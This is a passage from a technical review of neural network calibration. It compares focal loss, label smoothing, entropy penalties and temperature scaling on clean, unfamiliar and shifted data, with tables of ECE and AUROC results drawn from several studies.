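If overconfidence appears late in training, stopping sooner might reduce it. Mukhoti and colleagues tried three stopping rules, keeping the network with the best ECE, cross-entropy or accuracy on held-out data. Focal loss gave lower test error and lower ECE than cross-entropy under all three. Stopping at the best ECE improved the calibration of the cross-entropy network, but its test error was considerably higher.

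Recent work has found the same pattern in newer models. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. In both, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose. Unlike Mukhoti and colleagues, they found that later training added little accuracy. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tracked cross-entropy training on seven combinations of network and dataset, with five runs of each. Calibration got worse over training in most of them. The exceptions were a network for food photographs and a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, where it improved marginally.

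This explanation holds for many networks, but it does not establish whether overconfidence should be corrected during training or afterwards. If late training only enlarged the last layer's weights, temperature scaling would be the natural fix, because it has almost the same effect as shrinking those weights. Training with a less confident loss has a clear advantage only if late training also destroys information about which predictions are likely to be wrong.

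Xie and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy removes information that temperature scaling needs. They split CIFAR-10 images by whether an early version of the network had high or low confidence on them. As training went on, confidence on the second group rose until it nearly matched confidence on the first. However, confidences near 100% can look the same on a graph even when the logits differ. With two classes, logit gaps of 8 and 12 give confidences of 99.97% and 99.999%, but dividing the gaps by a temperature of 4 gives 88% and 95%. Temperature scaling may therefore still have been able to recover the difference between the groups.

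Their proposed remedy provides somewhat better evidence. They keep a frozen copy of the early model and train again with two added penalties. One keeps the new model's predictions close to the copy's, and the other keeps them close to a second set of predictions, based on how near each example's early features lie to the average features of each class. On CIFAR-100 this cut clean ECE from 9.2% to 1.3%. With a late copy instead, ECE was 6.2%. They did not try a late copy with rescaled logits, so the early copy's clear advantage could again be due to logit scale.

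An experiment by Ni and colleagues suggests that at least part of the problem lies in the last layer. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer for a few passes while randomly switching off some of its weights. Calibration improved without a loss of accuracy. They present their method as a form of training, but the experiment shows that one can correct some overconfidence afterwards without changing the features.

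### The test on unfamiliar images

Mukhoti and colleagues examined whether focal loss also helps on unfamiliar data. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and on CIFAR-10 test images with Gaussian noise at the highest of five severities, taken from CIFAR-10-C. They used the entropy of each prediction as the uncertainty score and measured how well it separated these images from clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives AUROC in percent, before temperature scaling. ResNet-110 has 110 layers, and Wide-ResNet has fewer but wider ones.

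| Network and unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing (their α = 0.05) | Brier score as the loss | Focal loss, γ = 3 | FLSD-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, house numbers | 61.71 | 68.68 | 94.80 | 96.74 | 90.83 |
| Wide-ResNet, house numbers | 96.82 | 84.63 | 94.51 | 98.19 | 98.29 |
| ResNet-110, noisy photographs | 77.53 | 72.17 | 84.09 | 82.27 | 85.05 |
| Wide-ResNet, noisy photographs | 81.06 | 71.10 | 85.03 | 82.17 | 87.05 |

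Both versions of focal loss beat cross-entropy in every row. The gain of about 35 points for ResNet-110 on house numbers is due in large part to an unusually weak baseline. With Wide-ResNet, cross-entropy already reached 96.82%, and focal loss added only about 1.5 points. On the noisy photographs, FLSD-53 gained 6 to 7.5 points.

Label smoothing did worse than cross-entropy in three of the four rows, by 5 to 12 points. On ResNet-110 it cut the clean ECE from 4.4% to 2.1% but made noisy photographs harder to detect. Label smoothing discards some of the information that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The experiment that supports focal loss therefore contradicts the general claim that less confident training helps on unfamiliar data. Neither Mukhoti and colleagues nor the groups that later repeated or extended the test trained a network with an entropy penalty, so these results don't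 directly support that loss.

Training on the Brier score came within 1 to 2 points of FLSD-53 on the noisy photographs and beat focal loss with a fixed γ of 3. On house numbers it beat FLSD-53 with one network and lost with the other. Unlike focal loss, the Brier score is a proper loss, so its results do not come from a built-in bias towards low confidence. But like focal loss, it has a much smaller gradient than cross-entropy on examples the network has already learned. With two classes, the gradient on the correct logit has magnitude 4p(1 − p)², which is 0.0004 at p = 0.99, against 0.01 for cross-entropy. This smaller gradient may be what helps here, and focal loss is only one way to get it.

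The experiment also provides little evidence about calibration. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that focal loss can detect unfamiliar images where temperature scaling fails. Temperature scaling changed the AUROC of the cross-entropy networks by less than 2.5 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. AUROC measures only the order of the uncertainty scores, which temperature scaling mostly preserves, so scaling had little chance of helping. It could still have brought confidence closer to accuracy on the noisy photographs.

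A high AUROC is not clearly desirable for those photographs, because they still show animals and vehicles from the ten classes. A network that recognised all of them despite the noise should stay confident, and its AUROC would then be about 50%. The test also covers only one type of corruption at one severity.

### Reruns and refinements of focal loss

Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022) repeated the experiment in *AdaFocal*, which proposes an improvement to focal loss. They had noticed that no single γ suits all predictions. On CIFAR-10, γ = 4 or 5 worked best for the least confident group of predictions but left a middle group underconfident, and γ = 3 worked better for that group.

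Their method, AdaFocal, sorts held-out examples into 15 groups by confidence after each pass and gives every group its own γ. It then updates each γ by the rule

γ_new = γ_old × exp(confidence_b − accuracy_b)

where the last two terms are the average confidence and accuracy of group b. If a group has 80% confidence and 70% accuracy, its γ rises by about 11%, which weakens the push on training examples with similar probabilities. If the group is underconfident, γ falls. When γ drops below 0.2, AdaFocal switches to inverse focal loss, −(1 + p)^γ log p, which gives extra weight to easy examples and so raises confidence. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, γ settled near 1 for the most confident groups and near its upper limit of 20 for the least confident.

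On ImageNet, the networks that Ghosh and colleagues trained with cross-entropy were already well calibrated or slightly underconfident, and FLSD-53 made them far too underconfident. For a 50-layer network, clean ECE rose from 2.9% with cross-entropy to 16.8% with FLSD-53. AdaFocal reached 1.9% by switching most groups to inverse focal loss, which raises confidence. These networks still misclassified about a quarter of the test images, so they may never have reached the stage at which Mukhoti and colleagues saw overconfidence develop. Unlike a fixed loss, AdaFocal can adjust to this, but only because it uses clean held-out data throughout training. This gives up part of the original argument, because AdaFocal, like temperature scaling, corrects confidence by an amount chosen on clean data.

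On unfamiliar images, Ghosh and colleagues could not reproduce the best result for ResNet-110 on house numbers. Focal loss with γ = 3 gave them 90.27%, not 96.74%. Their figures for FLSD-53 were lower than the original ones in every case:

| Network and unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | FLSD-53, original | FLSD-53, rerun | AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, house numbers | 61.71 | 90.83 | 90.33 | 96.09 |
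| Wide-ResNet, house numbers | 96.82 | 98.29 | 93.08 | 96.63 |
| ResNet-110, noisy photographs | 77.53 | 85.05 | 82.06 | 84.96 |
| Wide-ResNet, noisy photographs | 81.06 | 87.05 | 80.00 | 89.52 |

In the rerun, FLSD-53 with Wide-ResNet did worse than cross-entropy on both kinds of image. Its score on the noisy photographs was 7 points lower than in the original paper, a drop larger than its original 6-point advantage. The rerun is not a complete replication, because its figures for cross-entropy, label smoothing and the Brier score match the original ones to two decimal places and so probably come from the same trained networks. Retraining with cross-entropy might have changed its score just as much. AdaFocal clearly beat cross-entropy in three cases and fell just short in the fourth.

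A second refinement deals with the same underconfidence without held-out data. Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) observed that focal loss looks only at the probability of the correct class. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is the same whether one rival class has 0.49 or nine rivals share the rest equally. Their dual focal loss is

L = −(1 − p + r)^γ log p

where r is the largest probability below p. At γ = 5, ordinary focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by 0.03 in both situations. Dual focal loss multiplies it by 0.95 when there is a close rival and by 0.05 when there is none, so training keeps working to separate the two leading classes. The aim is to curb overconfidence without pushing confidence too low. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* takes issue with this account: *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) reports that the loss as implemented acts in the opposite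 direction to the stated principle. If so, good results with it do not confirm the explanation.

Tao and colleagues ran the detection test on two other networks, again trained on CIFAR-10, with a single random seed. The table gives AUROC before temperature scaling.

| Network and unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier score as the loss | Inverse focal loss | FLSD-53 | Dual focal loss |
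|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, house numbers | 94.32 | 78.88 | 93.59 | 92.41 | 92.48 | 94.34 |
| DenseNet-121, house numbers | 84.43 | 78.79 | 94.65 | 74.08 | 89.59 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-50, noisy photographs | 86.23 | 72.01 | 90.21 | 77.81 | 89.45 | 87.93 |
| DenseNet-121, noisy photographs | 87.61 | 73.67 | 87.38 | 76.72 | 89.47 | 89.56 |

FLSD-53 beat cross-entropy in three rows, but by only 2 to 5 points, and did worse in the first. The Brier score gave the best result in two rows. Dual focal loss led in the other two, by margins far too small to be meaningful with one seed. Label smoothing again trailed cross-entropy in every row, this time by 6 to 15 points. The best support for the idea behind focal loss comes from inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to easy examples and made detection worse than with cross-entropy in all four rows, by 8 to 11 points in three of them.

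In other tests, the benefits of focal loss depended heavily on the network and the data, even on clean images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025), focal loss had an ECE of 6.6% with one type of network and 14.9% with another on a version of CIFAR-100, and it calibrated worse there than a baseline with no calibration method. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues found it underconfident with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. When they trained networks on images of house numbers, average accuracy was 66% with focal loss and 97% with cross-entropy. The spread across the five runs is consistent with two of them failing completely, with the network doing no better than if it had always guessed the most common digit.

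### Calibration error after a change of domain

Xie and colleagues measured calibration under a change of domain, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiments measured detection. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge, on SciQ's science questions, and on CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. The table gives ECE in percent.

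| Test questions | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Early-model penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (clean data) | 6.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| SciQ | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4 | 21.8 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Focal loss reduced ECE relative to cross-entropy by 11% to 23% on the three new sets, compared with a third on clean data. It also lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by almost 3 points. Label smoothing, which did better than focal loss on clean data, gave no benefit on ARC-Challenge. Its gain on SciQ depends on how the predictions are grouped. With groups of equal size, its calibration error was 7.7%, against 6.6% for cross-entropy.

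The penalties based on an early model roughly halved ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA and cut it further on SciQ, which suggests that changes to training can improve calibration beyond the data used for tuning. However, ECE was still 9% to 12% on two of the three sets. Xie and colleagues did not include temperature scaling in this comparison, so the results don't establish whether the penalties improve on ordinary training followed by recalibration, only that they improve on uncorrected training.

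## The case for ordinary training followed by recalibration

Fitting a temperature takes so little compute that uncorrected cross-entropy is too weak a baseline for losses that reduce confidence. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, recalibrated every network before comparing them and found that ordinary training usually gave better calibration. They argue that overconfidence is harmless if it can be corrected later. Recalibration works well only if the network's logits still separate easy examples from hard ones, and they think penalising confidence during training removes some of that information. A network trained with such a penalty can then be well calibrated at the end of training but hard to improve by recalibration.

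*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) supports the premise that much of a typical model's calibration error is overconfidence or underconfidence on average, which temperature scaling removes.

### Calibration error before and after scaling

Wang and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and an eight-layer network on 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics). They compared ordinary cross-entropy against label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the logits to the loss. For each penalty, they used the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before scaling, then fitted T on held-out data. The table gives ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

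| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 (α = 0.01) | 1.01 → 0.80 (γ = 1) | 1.85 → 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 (α = 0.05) | 3.00 → 1.39 (γ = 3) | 2.93 → 2.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 (α = 0.09) | 2.34 → 2.14 (γ = 5) | 8.07 → 3.92 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 (α = 0.09) | 3.82 → 3.77 (γ = 5) | 13.31 → 2.71 |

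Cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset before temperature scaling. After scaling, it had the lowest on all three image datasets and came second to the L1 penalty on the newsgroup posts. Its leads over focal loss on SVHN and over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 are smaller than the variation between runs, so those two results are effectively ties. The best temperatures for the cross-entropy networks were between 1.8 and 4.2. For the other losses they were between 0.76 and 1.5, so scaling had less to correct.

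The result also holds with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out predictions at similar confidence. When Wang and colleagues used this method, cross-entropy had the lowest average ECE on all four datasets, although its lead was tiny on SVHN and the newsgroup posts.

Focal loss at these strengths also lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.3 on CIFAR-100 and 13.7 on the newsgroup posts. Label smoothing never lowered it by as much as one point.

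Both losses need careful tuning. Small changes in strength could raise ECE sharply, and the best strength varied between datasets. The uncorrected cross-entropy network was overconfident by about 3 points on SVHN and 20 on CIFAR-100, so a penalty has far more overconfidence to correct on CIFAR-100. When Wang and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, the best strength fell as the training set grew and accuracy improved.

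Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, measured how calibration changes with the smoothing strength α on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. ECE was 3.7% without smoothing, 3.2% at α = 0.05, 6.5% at α = 0.1 and 18.0% at α = 0.3, while accuracy barely changed. The best temperature also varies between datasets, but trying another temperature doesn't require retraining the model.

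### Matching the average without matching each example

Wang and colleagues explain their results by saying that the penalties match average confidence to average accuracy but do not adjust confidence for each example. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) showed why this can lower ECE. If a classifier is overconfident in every confidence group, the gaps between confidence and accuracy all have the same sign, and ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. As long as no group becomes underconfident, lowering every confidence by three points then lowers ECE by three points, even if the network has learned nothing about which answers are doubtful.

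Suppose a two-class test set has 80 easy images and 20 hard ones. Two networks each classify 95% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones correctly, so each has an overall accuracy of 90%.

| Network | Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images | ECE | Lowest ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 99.9% | 89% | 7.8% | 0%, at T = 2.5 |
| Right on average | 91% | 86% | 6.4% | 4.2%, at T ≈ 0.8 |

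The overconfident network's logits are all too large by the same factor, so a single temperature corrects them. The other network's average confidence is exactly 90%, but it is underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones. No single temperature can correct both errors, because raising it worsens the underconfidence and lowering it worsens the overconfidence.

The reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 similarly show that, after temperature scaling, the networks trained with label smoothing and the L1 penalty were still overconfident on their least confident predictions.

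After every training epoch, Wang and colleagues also searched for the temperature T that gave the lowest ECE on the test set, which is the best that temperature scaling could do at that point. With label smoothing, this minimum ECE began to rise partway through training, and it rose earlier and further at larger α. Since they refitted T each time, a change in the overall size of the logits cannot explain the rise. They suspect that the network learns easy examples first and fits hard ones later, while smoothing limits its confidence on the easy ones, until the two kinds are difficult to tell apart.

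To check this, they sorted the training images by how early the network had permanently learned to classify them correctly. With cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly separated early images from late ones. With label smoothing and the L1 penalty, they fell into a narrow range with little separation. A temperature could undo the narrowing, but not the overlap between early and late images.

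*Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) offers a more favourable reading, attributing the better calibration from softened labels to smaller features, the numbers the last layer turns into logits. Dividing the features by some number has almost the same effect as dividing the logits by it, so training with soft labels would amount to built-in temperature scaling. If that were the whole effect, fitting the temperature T afterwards would leave a smoothed network and one trained on cross-entropy equally well calibrated, but in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons it did not.

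Guo, Ross and colleagues independently found the same shortfall in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024). They trained networks for 800 passes with α = 0.05. After temperature scaling, label smoothing had a higher ECE than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (1.9% against 1.4%), CIFAR-100 (6.5% against 5.6%) and STL-10, another set of photographs (2.1% against 1.3%). They attribute this to the tight clusters of features that label smoothing produces. A misclassified image's features tend to lie close to the centre of the wrong class, so the network is confident in its mistake.

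This criticism applies much more to label smoothing than to the other two losses. Singh and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 93.8% with cross-entropy, 93.6% with an entropy penalty, 92.4% with focal loss and only 73.5% with label smoothing. In their theoretical argument, Singh and colleagues treat the three losses as variants of one another, but the networks trained with them behaved very differently.

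### Inverse focal loss

If penalising confidence discards useful information, encouraging it might preserve more. Wang and colleagues first tried label smoothing and the L1 penalty with negative strengths, but accuracy collapsed or training failed. They then proposed inverse focal loss, which gives easy examples more weight, and AdaFocal later borrowed it. Compared with cross-entropy, its gradient at γ = 3 is about 5.8 times as large for an example with p = 0.9 and about half as large for one with p = 0.1.

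Inverse focal loss made the networks more overconfident, and the best temperature rose with γ. But after temperature scaling, it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. So a loss can worsen a network's initial calibration and still make it easier to recalibrate.

The gain from inverse focal loss did not extend to every dataset, since cross-entropy remained the best choice on SVHN and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best on the newsgroup posts. Inverse focal loss also lost its advantage on CIFAR-10 when histogram binning replaced temperature scaling. In later tests by Tao and colleagues, it made unfamiliar images harder to detect, which is a further reason not to adopt it based on its recalibrated ECE.

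### Why Mukhoti and colleagues found the opposite for focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues had already compared the losses after temperature scaling, and focal loss did much better in their comparison. The table gives ECE in percent before and after scaling. SST is a set of film reviews that the network classifies as favourable or unfavourable.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing (their α = 0.05) | Focal loss, γ = 3 | FLSD-53 |
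|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 → 3.42 | 7.81 → 4.01 | 5.13 → 1.97 | 4.50 → 2.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.05 → 4.43 | 11.02 → 5.89 | 8.64 → 3.95 | 8.56 → 4.12 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 15.33 → 2.88 | 4.84 → 4.84 | 2.13 → 2.13 | 3.03 → 1.64 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 → 4.27 | 12.89 → 7.52 | 4.15 → 1.25 | 3.73 → 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 → 1.35 | 2.96 → 1.67 | 1.48 → 1.42 | 1.55 → 0.95 |
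| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.41 → 1.09 | 2.09 → 2.09 | 1.55 → 1.02 | 1.87 → 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 3.23 → 0.92 | 4.26 → 1.84 | 1.69 → 0.97 | 1.56 → 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 4.52 → 1.31 | 1.88 → 1.82 | 1.32 → 1.26 | 1.22 → 1.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 → 5.48 | 15.23 → 6.51 | 1.87 → 1.87 | 1.76 → 1.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 17.92 → 2.39 | 4.79 → 2.54 | 8.67 → 3.51 | 6.92 → 2.19 |
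| SST | 7.37 → 2.62 | 4.84 → 4.11 | 16.05 → 1.78 | 9.19 → 1.83 |

After scaling, FLSD-53 had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all eleven rows, and focal loss with γ = 3 did in eight. Label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy in every row and the highest of the four losses in ten. The two papers therefore largely agree on label smoothing.

The two papers also disagree less about focal loss than their conclusions suggest. Both used γ = 3 on CIFAR-10, where ECE after scaling for Mukhoti and colleagues' four networks was within 0.07 points of the cross-entropy result, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On the newsgroup posts, a fixed γ did worse than cross-entropy in both papers. They clearly conflict only on CIFAR-100, where focal loss reduced ECE after scaling for all four of Mukhoti and colleagues' networks but raised it for the single network in Wang and colleagues' paper.

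The choice of γ probably accounts for part of this conflict. Wang and colleagues chose the γ with the lowest ECE before scaling, which favours a value large enough to correct overconfidence during training. On CIFAR-100 they chose γ = 5, which lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50 with γ = 3 was slightly more accurate than the same network with cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues' own results show that their selection rule put focal loss at a disadvantage. On the newsgroup posts, focal loss with γ = 5 did worse than cross-entropy after scaling, but focal loss with γ = 1 did better.

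The choice of γ matters much less if a temperature will be fitted after training. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an ECE of 12.9%, 8.6% and 5.1% before temperature scaling at γ = 1, 2 and 3. After scaling, the figures were 2.3%, 2.2% and 2.0%, compared with 3.4% for cross-entropy. Raising γ therefore mostly changed the scale of the logits, but even γ = 1 gave this network a lower ECE than temperature scaling achieved with cross-entropy.

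The networks also differ. Wang and colleagues' 32-layer network, trained with cross-entropy, correctly classified 64.6% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 76.7% for Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50. Depth alone is an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues got similar results with a 110-layer network. Of the four networks Mukhoti and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, the 110-layer one also benefited least from focal loss.

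The remaining difference between the two papers is how they fitted the temperature T. Mukhoti and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the lowest held-out ECE, while Wang and colleagues used steps of 0.01. A step of 0.1 is proportionally coarser when the best T is near 1, as it is for focal loss, so it should have hurt focal loss more than cross-entropy.

The fitted temperature can nevertheless change which method has the lower ECE. Liu and colleagues and *ACLS* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2023) both report 93.2% accuracy and 5.85% ECE for an uncorrected ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues then used T = 3.9 and reached an ECE of 2.3%, while *ACLS* used T = 2.9 and reached 3.7%. Label smoothing without scaling had an ECE of 2.8%, which is higher than that of recalibrated cross-entropy in Liu and colleagues' paper but lower than in *ACLS*.

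ECE ignores ranking, so test cross-entropy is a better measure of whether training has destroyed information. After temperature scaling, Mukhoti and colleagues' networks trained with focal loss (γ = 3) had lower test cross-entropy than the ordinarily trained ones in all nine image comparisons. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the cross-entropy was 0.87 with focal loss, 1.07 with ordinary training and 1.20 with label smoothing. Ordinary training did better than focal loss on both text datasets. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the temperature to minimise ECE, so a different temperature might narrow these gaps. Even so, the image results are evidence against the claim that a moderate focal loss destroys information that recalibration needs.

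### Penalising only large gaps

Liu and colleagues accept that a constant penalty on confidence can do damage, but they correct the penalty instead of giving it up. In their analysis, label smoothing, focal loss and the entropy penalty all push the gaps between the top logit and the others towards zero, where every class has the same probability. For focal loss the argument relies on the loose entropy bound described earlier, so it is weaker there. Their margin-based label smoothing leaves small gaps alone:

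L = −log p_y + λ Σ_k max(0, z_max − z_k − m)

Here z_max is the largest logit, λ is the weight of the penalty and m is the margin. The experiments fixed λ at 0.1 and used m = 6 for CIFAR-10 and the newsgroup posts and m = 10 for the other datasets. With ten classes, gaps of 6 to every other class give a confidence of about 98%. Label smoothing at α = 0.05 aims for gaps of 5.2, so the two methods limit confidence at similar levels. But label smoothing pulls all the wrong classes towards the same gap, whereas the margin penalty lets the gaps differ as long as they stay within the margin, so a network can still represent one wrong class as more plausible than another.

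The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling for photographs of 200 bird species and for the newsgroup posts.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Margin-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 6.75 → 2.00 | 5.16 → 3.05 | 8.41 → 2.45 | 2.78 → 1.72 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 22.75 → 3.01 | 8.07 → 3.69 | 10.80 → 3.33 | 5.40 → 2.09 |

The margin-based penalty had the lowest ECE after scaling on both, and cross-entropy came second. On CIFAR-10, focal loss beat cross-entropy after scaling, by 1.3% to 2.3% with ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues state that their method without scaling outperforms cross-entropy with scaling in all cases. Their figures support this on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but recalibrated cross-entropy was clearly better on the bird photographs and the newsgroup posts.

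The margin method's lead on CIFAR-10 also depends on how one measures calibration. Park and colleagues report an ECE of 1.2% for the method with ResNet-50, but 3.2% when each confidence group contains the same number of predictions.

On the full ImageNet, Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of ordinary training from 9.1% to 1.9%. Without scaling, the ECE was 2.3% with label smoothing, 4.1% with the margin method and 8.6% with an entropy penalty. Focal loss reached 1.8%, but its accuracy was 2.2 points lower than ordinary training's. None of the groups fitted a temperature to a network trained with an entropy penalty, so Wang and colleagues' thesis remains untested for that loss.

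### The cost of held-out data

Recalibration also has drawbacks. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) notes that the result depends on the quality of the held-out data, and that those examples are no longer available for training. Wang and colleagues' experiments partly address the second drawback. Temperature scaling needed only a small held-out set to reach a low ECE, and cross-entropy kept its overall advantage as they varied the set's size.

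Temperature scaling is also less effective when someone needs probabilities for more than the top answer, such as a doctor who wants to know how likely the second diagnosis is. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) found that temperature scaling did not improve the calibration of the full set of class probabilities.

Wang and colleagues suggested designing training and recalibration together instead of choosing between them. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) does a version of this by building the recalibration step into training.

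All these comparisons after temperature scaling used clean test data. Wang and colleagues left the study of shifted data to future work, although they thought calibration might matter most there in practice. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that label smoothing, focal loss and their own method still needed proper study under shift.

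## Whether calibration holds on corrupted and shifted images

The simplest argument for using losses that lower confidence is that they offset the overconfidence caused by shift. Suppose a classifier has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on clean images. With a new camera, its accuracy falls to 80% but its confidence stays at 90%, a gap of 10 points. Lowering every confidence by 8 points cuts that gap to 2 but creates a gap of 8 on clean images. The classifier handles the new camera's images no better than before. It is now underconfident on clean images, and the drop in accuracy under shift happens to cancel most of that underconfidence.

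If a loss does only this, its advantage under shift should come with worse calibration on clean data. Recalibrating on clean data should also remove the advantage, because the fitted temperature restores the missing 8 points. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by a T somewhat larger than the best value for clean data should work just as well as the loss.

Shrinking the logits lowers confidence more on some images than on others. With two classes, halving a logit gap of 8 lowers confidence from 99.97% to 98.2%, while halving a gap of 4 lowers it from 98.2% to 88.1%. If corrupted images have smaller gaps than clean ones, they lose more confidence, and the trade-off is better than subtracting the same amount from every image would suggest. Temperature scaling has the same effect, so this does not favour a training loss over recalibration.

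### Natural shifts on eight tasks

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest test on natural shifts, with 420 image classifiers across eight tasks. Four tasks are medical: finding tumours in tissue slides stained by other laboratories, reading chest X-rays from another hospital, grading diabetic eye disease in other countries, and judging breast density on other scanners. The other four cover animals photographed by cameras in new places, drawings and paintings instead of photographs, and two sets of everyday categories whose test images come from subgroups missing from the training data.

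For each task, they trained six kinds of network from random weights, using cross-entropy, label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss, or label smoothing and the entropy penalty together. They fixed α at 0.05 and β at 0.1 for all eight tasks because these values gave the best average calibration on clean data. They did not tune any loss on the shifted images, which matches the situation of anyone who deploys a classifier without knowing what images it will be given.

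Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with an entropy penalty gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two datasets of everyday categories, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither smoothing nor the entropy penalty was as consistent alone. Accuracy was similar for all the losses, so the lower Brier scores probably come more from better probability estimates than from fewer mistakes.

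The loss formulas suggest that the combination did better because it lowers confidence considerably more than either part alone. With 17 classes, as in Living17, one of the datasets, an entropy penalty of β = 0.1 caps confidence on a clear-cut example at 99.9%, and smoothing with α = 0.05 caps it at 95.3%. Together they cap it at 91.2%. The entropy penalty weakens as confidence approaches 100%, and smoothing keeps the network out of that range, so the penalty has much more effect than it would alone.

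Its advantage disappeared after Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated the networks, and no loss then consistently beat cross-entropy. For nearly all the recalibration methods, a significance test across datasets and networks found no significant difference between the training losses. They conclude that people who plan to recalibrate don't need a special loss.

### Recalibrating with unrelated images

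For single models, the best calibration under shift came from adding unrelated images to the held-out data. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary held-out images, labelled each with equal probability for all K classes, and then fitted T in the usual way.

For example, suppose a two-class network gives every image the same logit gap and classifies 90 of 100 held-out images correctly. The best-fitting temperature sets its confidence to 90%. Adding ten textures, each labelled with half the probability on each class, lowers that confidence to 95/110, or 86%. On shifted images with 80% accuracy, this reduces overconfidence from 10 points to 6, but it makes the network underconfident by 4 points on clean images.

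Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so the textures can only have helped it by changing the overall level of confidence. This fits the study's finding that the textures improved calibration under shift even when they looked nothing like the task's images, as with medical scans. Temperature scaling with textures also did at least as well as energy-based scaling, a method designed for shifted data that sets a separate temperature for each image. When all the recalibration methods were given the textures, the differences between them were not significant.

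Networks trained with label smoothing and the entropy penalty, without recalibration, were statistically indistinguishable from networks recalibrated with textures. On five of the eight datasets, methods that lowered ECE under shift tended to raise it on clean images, most visibly when the held-out data included textures.

### Pretrained networks and ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, such as CLIP and DINOv2. These were better calibrated under shift, whatever the loss or recalibration method. One network type showed this improvement with pretrained weights but not when trained from random weights, so network size alone doesn't explain it. The ranking of the losses changed little. Label smoothing plus the entropy penalty gave the best uncorrected calibration under shift on six of eight datasets, though it often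 did worse on clean data. Recalibrating with textures still gave better calibration than leaving the outputs uncorrected.

Combining three networks into an ensemble improved calibration further. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while fitting one to the averaged output usually gave lower ECE on clean data. This is because the average of the members' probabilities is less confident than the members are when they disagree, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks tends to be underconfident on clean images. Fitting a temperature after averaging corrects that underconfidence but also removes some of the protection under shift.

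Textures often made ensembles' calibration worse, even on shifted images. Averaging had already lowered confidence, and the textures probably lowered it too far. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member. They got their best results overall by combining this with pretrained networks.

### Artificial corruptions

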